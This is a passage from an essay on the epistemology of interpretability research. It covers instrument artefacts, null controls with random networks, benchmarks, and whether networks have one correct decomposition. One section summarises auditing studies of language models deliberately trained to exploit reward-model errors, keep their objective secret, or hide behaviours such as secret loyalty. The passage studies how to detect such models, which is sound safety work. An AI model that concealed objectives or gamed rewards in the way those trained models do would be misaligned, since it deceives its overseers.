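Philosophers disagree about what exposed the error. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) reports that Nicolas Rasmussen used the case to argue against *robustness*, the idea that agreement between independent methods is a mark of reality. For 15 years, microscopists had taken pictures from a variety of preparation techniques as support for mesosomes, and then they decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen also denied that microscopists had used robustness to choose between conflicting observations. According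 to the paper's abstract, Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research shows that the more robust evidence ended up counting against mesosomes, and that microscopists did rely on robustness.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubted that robustness mattered much. He thought microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", trusting pictures as far as they have reason to trust the process that made them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* adds that, in Hudson's view, people who relied on robustness would never have believed in mesosomes. The entry also raises a difficulty for Culp. Nobody has found a way to measure degrees of robustness, so robustness can't determine which side has the better evidence when some methods show a structure and others do not.

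Given this arithmetic, each of them seems partly right. Early agreement between techniques counted for little if most of them used chemical fixation and so shared an error. But counting methods does not show whether they are independent, so microscopists had to find out what osmium does to a membrane, which is the kind of causal evidence that Hudson emphasised.

A researcher can be right even when the methods used to check a finding are not strongly independent. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* describes how George Palade confirmed in 1955, with two fixatives, that the fluid inside cells contains small particles. The particles are real, and biologists now call them ribosomes. Both fixatives could have created the same artefact, but Palade also found that the particles were especially abundant in fast-growing and glandular cells, a pattern that a fixative would not obviously produce.

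Artefacts can carry information too. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* reports that mesosome-like structures often appear in bacteria exposed to antibacterial agents, apparently because the agents have altered their membranes. Microbiologists were wrong about what mesosomes were, but their images may still have contained information about the state of the cell.

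### When the result is the only test of the instrument

Experimenters judge a result partly by whether the instrument was working, but they may judge the instrument by whether it gave the right result. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress* in 1985. His main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. This could mean that there were no waves of the kind Weber reported or that the other detectors were bad, and a good detector was one that would find the waves if they existed. Rasmussen thought research on mesosomes had been circular in the same way.

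The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave experiments were not at all typical. Physicists can usually calibrate an instrument with a substitute signal they already understand. The encyclopedia's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which should reproduce the known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. If a sample has to sit in oil, the oil's spectrum should appear too, and finding this expected artefact is another reason to trust the instrument.

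Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding them pulses of known energy. This did not settle the matter by itself, because Weber could answer that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Franklin pointed to other evidence against him. For instance, Weber had found coincidences between his recordings and another laboratory's that, because of a time-zone mistake, were actually more than four hours apart. He had accidentally shown that his method found the effect even in data that could not contain it.

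Researchers can therefore avoid Collins's circle when they agree on a calibration signal or can arrange a case with nothing to find. In interpretability, they can often arrange such a case. Agreeing on a calibration signal is harder, because a large language model has no concept whose internal form everyone already knows, and so no equivalent of the hydrogen lines.

### Do interpretability tools make independent errors?

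Several tools can agree on a mistaken finding if they all depend on the same examples. Suppose an investigator trains a linear probe to detect deception in a language model. She then finds a sparse autoencoder latent that points in roughly the same direction, and shows that pushing activations that way makes the model lie more. She probably chose the latent because it was active on her deceptive examples. If every deceptive example also disobeyed an instruction, as in the training data of some published lie detectors, the probe and the latent may both track disobedience. Pushing activations in that direction may then increase lying because a disobedient model lies more in her tests.

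Probes, autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and the linear form of distributed alignment search all assume the linear representation hypothesis. How much this shared assumption matters depends on the claim. If a probe and an autoencoder agree on a direction for Monday, that is fairly good evidence that the activations distinguish Monday from other days. But their agreement is no evidence against the weekdays being arranged in a circle, because neither tool could have returned that result.

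A second tool provides stronger evidence when it could fail for different reasons than the first. Nanda and colleagues found, without a probe, that some components of Othello-GPT draw information from every other move, and used this to support their "mine" and "yours" labels. Olah and colleagues examined the weights leading into their curve detectors as well as images that activated them. Weights do not depend on which texts or images an investigator collected. A model's behaviour can provide further evidence, but unrepresentative prompts can make both behaviour and activations misleading.

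Even so, researchers rarely know how often two interpretability tools raise the same false alarm, and they need that number for the calculation. To estimate it, they have to run both tools on systems where they already know the answer.

### A processor with a published design

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this for the methods of neuroscience in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record in a brain.

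They first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to small parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. That left 385 whose removal stopped one or two of the games. Each of these helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that the other games did not happen to need in the test. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip could mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

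Other methods also gave results familiar from neuroscience. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron responds more strongly to certain stimuli, although these transistors have no special role in vision. Averaged activity had a frequency spectrum like that of brain recordings. A method that reduces many signals to a few did detect the chip's clock and when the chip switched between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how it works. But none of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers through its arithmetic unit.

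A brain is very different from a processor, as Jonas and Kording acknowledged, so methods that fail on the chip might still work on neurons. Treating a whole game as a behaviour is also open to objection, because someone who compared programs that differed by a single instruction might have found the adder. The study still shows that removing parts, measuring preferences and averaging activity can all give results that look like discoveries in neuroscience even when they explain little about how a system computes. Before the study, a neuroscientist could have taken such results as a sign that the methods were working.

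### Networks with planted answers

Interpretability researchers can build a known answer into a network. Tracr does this by compiling programs into networks, but the resulting weights look quite unlike trained ones. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to perform indirect object identification through a circuit they had specified in advance. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can measure how often a search method ranks a real connection above an irrelevant one.

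In ordinary networks, researchers have to rely on a score similar to the recovery figure for the circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit with a perfect score could still include the wrong connections, and researchers could detect this only in the model with a planted circuit, where the correct connections are known.

A planted answer can also be a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed errors. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors and to keep its objective secret. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests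 that it had learned something more general than a list of tricks.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all identified the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not identify the objective.

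This was a blind test with a known answer, which is rare in the field. But it doesn't isolate what internal tools contributed, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data, which included documents about the errors the model exploited. A team could find those documents and guess the hidden objective from them. If a model developed a hidden objective by accident, nobody would have written documents explaining it.

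In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess and gave an AI agent different tools for investigating them. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use other language models to produce varied prompts and then examine the answers.

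Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models were easier to audit if they had learned their behaviour from documents than from examples of the behaviour. This is a good reason not to apply success rates on planted behaviours to behaviours that arise by themselves, which could be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour. Julian Minder and colleagues gave another reason in 2025, when they showed that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces of the topic in its activations even on unrelated text. An interpretability tool could therefore succeed by detecting traces of recent special training, although mixing ordinary text into the training made these traces weaker.

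Tests of this kind also tend to measure hits and leave out false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so its results do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An 80% hit rate gives a likelihood ratio of 4 if the false-alarm rate is 20%. If the false-alarm rate is also 80%, the ratio is 1, and the agent's report is no evidence of a hidden behaviour. To measure false alarms, researchers have to include cases where there is nothing to find.

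### The salmon and the random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis showed activity in the fish. The scan covered 8,064 small volumes, or voxels, and 16 of them passed a threshold that noise alone should pass once in a thousand times, or in about eight voxels. When they corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared.

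In a *null control*, researchers run an instrument where there is nothing to find. Chadwick ran one when he visited Pettersson's laboratory, by arranging for no particles to reach the screen. In interpretability, a natural candidate is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. This differs from control tasks for probes, which randomise the labels rather than the network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions of each, for example by replacing every weight matrix with noise with the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the trained and random versions and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model described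 each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. Researchers usually count a latent as interpretable if its description leads to correct judgements.

In many cases, trained and random models had similar scores, and the autoencoders rebuilt their activations about equally well by common measures. The researchers also tested a version of the trained model that gave a word a new random code each time it appeared. The descriptions for this version were hardly better than guessing. The score can therefore be low when the input has no stable structure, but it doesn't reliably show whether the network has learned anything.

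The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activity in the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which fits the expectation that latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way. Most of what the autoencoders found there was probably simple, such as the presence of a particular word.

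A random network that processes real text differs from a dead fish in that different words still produce different activations. A latent that responds to "the" in a random network does detect "the", and Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might be describing such a network faithfully. But its readable latents are not evidence of learned computation. The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The later title is about the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

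Other results limit how far the finding extends. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, while useful chess concepts need not be rare or tied to a single move.

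*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that such controls should be routine. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive or not, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. It would not remove effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network. Such effects can come from real properties of the input that pass through any network.

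The remedy is to compare a result with the same analysis of random networks. One standard way to do this is to compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

If a trained network beats 99 random ones, p is 0.01. If researchers compare it with only one random network, p cannot be lower than 0.5, although a large gap may still persuade people. Méloux and colleagues report that testing against random networks removed some false discoveries from probing and considerably shrank the remaining effects.

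Researchers can choose among several nulls, each of which tests a different claim. They can randomise every weight, reset only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a copy of the network from partway through training. If a probe for grammatical number works equally well after they reset a block, the result is not evidence that the block computes grammatical number, though the information might still pass through it.

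Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and a probe that scores higher on the trained network may be detecting any of them. In the formatting test, several lie detectors tracked obedience instead of lying. A random network has neither, so these detectors would probably have beaten the random control easily despite detecting the wrong thing.

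### Comparison with something simpler

A tool can pass a null control and still find only what a much simpler method would also find. *MIB* compares tools with simpler methods at locating *causal variables*, the intermediate quantities in an explanation of how a model solves a task. In adding 12 and 9, for instance, one such variable is whether to carry a 1. Each method has to identify where the model stores the variable and which features of the activation there hold it. The benchmark then replaces those features with their values from another prompt. If the method is right, the model's answer should change as it would if only the carry had changed.

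*MIB* compares methods whose features are single entries of the activation (which it calls neurons), latents from a sparse autoencoder, or directions from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS did best, and latents did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues tested the methods on both heavily studied and little-studied tasks, and kept a private test set, so people could not easily tune a method to the examples.

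DAS had an advantage because it trains on examples of how the answer should change after a swap, which is very close to how *MIB* scores it, while an autoencoder trains only to rebuild activations. The comparison with neurons is more damaging to autoencoders, since nobody trains neurons to be good features for an investigator. Splitting and absorption may partly explain the autoencoders' poor result, because a variable spread over many latents is hard to swap cleanly. DAS's high score also calls for some caution, because a benchmark that scores swaps by their effect on the output may not detect the normally unused routes that Makelov and colleagues described.

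Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result with probes in 2025. They tested whether classifiers built on autoencoder latents beat ordinary ones in difficult conditions, such as when there were few examples or many wrong labels. Across 113 datasets the latents sometimes helped, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The latents had also seemed good at exposing faulty datasets and accidental correlations. The paper could have reported this as a success if the researchers had not also tried simple methods without autoencoders, which found the same problems about as well.

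Comparing a tool with a simpler baseline can also mislead if researchers use the tool badly. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that edit activations, and sparse autoencoders did poorly even among those. Later that year, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that part of the problem was how people chose the autoencoders' latents. Few latents both respond to a concept in the input and push the model to write about it. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering with sparse autoencoders improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that train on labelled examples.

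All these comparisons involve concepts that someone has already named, so they do not test sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration. A fair test of that use would compare them with another method that needs no labels, such as giving the same texts to a language model and asking it to list how they differ.

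## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Two tools can pass every test for artefacts and still divide the same network into different parts. Both results can be right. For example, two different sets of 16,384 directions can each rebuild the activations with a small error, just as a field can measure both one hectare and about 2.47 acres. The results conflict only if someone also claims that one set gives the parts the network really has. Realists about decomposition think some set would fit that description. Perspectivists and pluralists think several sets can be correct, or useful, for different purposes.

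### Joints and recurring parts

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", Plato's image. Single neurons and attention heads are the obvious places to divide a network, but they have disappointed researchers because they often respond to several unrelated things. A realist concludes that researchers have been dividing networks in the wrong places.

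There is some reason to expect networks to have natural divisions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks handle new inputs well because they reuse the same computation for many inputs. Researchers have also found structure they did not expect. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition (addition on a clock face). It used a Fourier transform, a strategy that people understood only in retrospect. As with the tuning fork, the description is short because of how the network itself works, since it relied on only a handful of frequencies.

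Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a strong form of realism. They hold that a network contains exactly one *ur-explanation*, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them, but they also require explanations to be falsifiable. An explanation can therefore depend on theory and still fail a test. For example, the claim that Othello-GPT stores "mine" and "yours" as directions assumes a lot about directions, but the probes used to test it could have failed.

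However, more than one decomposition can match the same activations. In the example of weekdays on a circle, a set of four latents along the axes and a set of seven latents, one for each day, both reconstruct every activation exactly.

Realists can also look for the same parts in other networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. It cites recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as support for the weak form.

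Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, offer some evidence that representations are similar as well. They trained one sparse autoencoder on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of latents. The shared latents explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Their activity also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as that of latents from separate autoencoders matched after training.

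Some of this agreement came from the training, which rewarded each model's latent values for reconstructing the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list can be learned for these four models. The models also processed the same text, so a comparison with random networks would help show whether the shared latents reflect more than patterns in that text.

Recurrence within one network is easier to study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because only the decoder directions had to match. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing latents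 from the stable group damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many from the unstable group.

The unstable latents did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. A realist can say that the region is a real part which the autoencoder cut up arbitrarily, while a pluralist can say that people are free to choose axes within it. Both should be careful about the stable latents, because the effects of a bias shared by every run will also recur. The sparsity penalty, for example, favours one latent per weekday under every seed.

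### Colours, rainbows and microscopes

The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) that every instrument answers from its own perspective. His model was colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, or cone, in the eye. A cone of kind i reduces incoming light to one number,

Rᵢ = ∫ Sᵢ(λ) L(λ) dλ,

where L(λ) is the light's intensity at wavelength λ and Sᵢ(λ) is the cone's sensitivity. Two lights that produce the same three numbers look the same, even if they contain different wavelengths. Someone with only two kinds of cone will see matches where most people see a difference. Giere thought that neither person sees the one true set of colours, but neither is making things up, because the light determines what each kind of eye will report. He extended this to telescopes and brain scanners, each of which responds to some aspects of an object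 and is blind to the rest.

On this view, asking whether a network really has seven weekday features or one circle is like asking whether two lights really match. Anjan Chakravartty and other critics replied that such facts are not perspectival. Someone with two kinds of cone can accept the fact that two lights match for an eye with three kinds. If every case is like this, perspectivism is ordinary realism with the conditions for each claim stated.

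Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) focuses on phenomena, which she defines as stable events that people can infer from different data, with different methods and background theories. Researchers working from one perspective can also criticise inferences made from another, so a result's acceptance within its own perspective does not establish that it is correct. On this view, someone could be a realist about the weekday cycle, which researchers have inferred both from a cluster of latents in GPT-2 and from the shape of the activations in Llama, without being a realist about any list of latents.

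Bas van Fraassen is more sceptical. He holds that science aims to be right about what people can observe, and that someone can accept a theory without believing what it says about things they cannot observe. In *Scientific Representation* (2008) he applied this to microscopes. When a lake reflects a tree, anyone can look at the tree and check that the reflection is an image of it. People can also see and photograph a rainbow, but it is not an image of a real coloured arch in the sky. Nobody can check the fine detail in a microscope image by looking at the specimen directly, so van Fraassen thinks people may treat the microscope as a device that creates new images, and stay neutral about whether these are images of anything.

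Hacking offered his argument from the lettered grid as an answer to this doubt. Van Fraassen objected that the argument assumes the shrinking process worked, which is part of what is in dispute.

His doubt applies more naturally to the features and mechanisms that people infer from activations than to the activations themselves, which anyone can read out of a computer. Someone who agreed with him could use an attribution graph to predict what a model will write without believing that the graph's parts exist. But she would have no explanation for why the graph's predictions about untried interventions were also correct.

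### Judging a list of parts by its use

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain living things through organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, if a sparse autoencoder splits a broad latent into narrow ones, that is not necessarily a mistake, because the narrow ones may suit some purposes better.

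Paulo and Belrose drew a similar conclusion from the differences between seeds, and recommended treating an autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Even Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in a way a pluralist could accept, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

The comparison with biology has a limit. A list of cells and a list of organs are compatible because cells make up organs. Two autoencoders of the same width that differ only in their random seed describe the network at the same level, so it is less clear how their lists of features relate.

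Pluralism could also become an excuse for never admitting that a result is an artefact, since any odd result can be called another perspective. Williams and colleagues do have standards that rule out some results. A latent labelled "starts with S" that does not activate on "short" gives wrong predictions, whatever it is used for. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 is harder to judge, because it worked better for controlling the model than for explaining it. A pluralist should therefore say in advance what a decomposition is for. Otherwise, she can always pick a standard that it happens to meet.

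Realists, by contrast, may have no test that identifies the privileged list. They might choose the shortest description, but a description's length depends on which elements are allowed in it, as it did for the square wave.

### How many explanations fit one small network

A realist hopes that strict enough tests will rule out all but one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to try every possibility. One network computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0.

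An even smaller network shows how several readings can arise. Let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂,

and count any output above 0.5 as 1.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe this network in logic gates, someone has to choose the value at which each hidden unit counts as "on". If h₁ is on from 1 upwards, it is an OR gate, and if it is on only at 2, it is an AND gate. The same choice applies to h₂. With h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, the output is "h₁ and not h₂", and with the gates swapped, it is "h₂ and not h₁". Both descriptions are correct for all four possible inputs.

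An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose she runs the network with one input at 1, so that h₂ is 1, but replaces h₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1. The account with h₁ as OR predicts 1, while the account with h₁ as AND predicts 0.

Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had two hidden layers of three units. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under swaps like the one above. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions did not give a single answer either.

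When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. The whole network does not necessarily rely on a circuit that can compute XOR by itself, and some of the competing explanations put the same algorithm in different places. Networks that learned several tasks at once also had fewer explanations per task, up to about four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to do many tasks, which gives realists some hope, but it also has far more parts to combine.

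Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They also doubt that everyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions but posit different basic entities.

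### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* applies a stricter rule of this kind to components of a network's weights. Latents and manifolds describe activations, which are the results of a computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training puts mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder Δ:

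W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece turns an activation h into (v·h)u. In other words, it measures how far h points along v and writes that amount of u. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each input. Training then looks for pieces that meet four conditions:

- together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights;
- as few as possible are necessary for any one input;
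- the output stays nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is switched off, wholly or partly;
- each piece is as simple as possible.

The third condition covers too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage. This is meant to prevent the splitting that affects autoencoders. Suppose a matrix passes the weekday circle on unchanged. A misleading decomposition could use one piece per day, each reading and writing along its own day's direction, plus a remainder so that everything adds up to the original matrix. It could then treat only today's piece as necessary. The output is correct with the other pieces off, but if the test also switches on the pieces for yesterday and tomorrow, the output becomes about 1.78 times as large as it should be.

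Two pieces are enough to pass the circle on accurately, but the pair is not unique. If the rest of the network treats the days alike, rotating both pieces of a good pair by a seventh of a circle gives another pair that is just as good.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and about 205 for each token. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders, which decompose activations, used nearly all their available latents. The pieces also spanned multiple attention heads. Removing the interaction between two pieces stopped several heads in one layer from attending to recent words, so no single head was the right unit for that behaviour.

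This is better evidence that the network has natural divisions than a list of pieces that gets longer as the tool gets larger. Still, the pieces agreed only modestly between runs with different random seeds. The average cosine similarity between a piece's directions and their closest matches in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues allow that many decompositions may be equally faithful.

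The third condition also held only approximately. The divergence from the original model's predictions, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. Pieces that the method had classified as unnecessary could therefore matter a great deal in some combinations. The researchers also say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is.

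A pluralist would also ask what the pieces are useful for. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand and got the model to complete emoticons with the letter "o". But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, even though they had picked an example that suited their method. Parameter decomposition is therefore still unproven as a means of control.

| Candidate unit | In its favour | Against it |
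|---|---|---|
| Neuron or attention head | everyone gets the same list | often responds to unrelated things |
| Direction, such as an autoencoder latent | often easy to name | the list changes with width, encoder and seed |
| Manifold | keeps the order of values such as days or ages | can have several equally good sets of axes |
| Piece of the weights | belongs to the network, and extra capacity does not split it | modest agreement between seeds |

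Neurons and attention heads are the only units that can be listed in only one way, and they are among the least helpful for explaining what a network does. Someone who believes that a network has one correct decomposition therefore needs more than agreement between runs to support that view.

### Results that would move each side

Realists would have their strongest evidence if methods with different assumptions found the same parts. Most comparisons so far run one method with many seeds. If an autoencoder and a decomposition of the weights found the same mechanisms in a large model, but did not agree on a network with random weights, the agreement would be hard to attribute to the tools. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes an easier test possible, because it recovers only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of texts. If those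 matched the pieces from a decomposition of the whole network, realists could argue that the choice of texts had not created them.

The case for pluralism would be stronger if the number of explanations stayed large under stricter rules and in networks that perform many tasks, or if the best decomposition for predicting a model's behaviour were repeatedly a poor one for changing it. Disagreement between seeds is weaker evidence for pluralism if it disappears when researchers compare regions instead of single latents, as it partly did for Gerasimov and colleagues.

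Networks compiled from written code would test both realism and pluralism, since the code is an obvious candidate for the true decomposition. If another description passed every test equally well, a realist would have to explain why the code is the better account, beyond the fact that it was written first. If no other description did, a pluralist would have to explain why only the code did so well.
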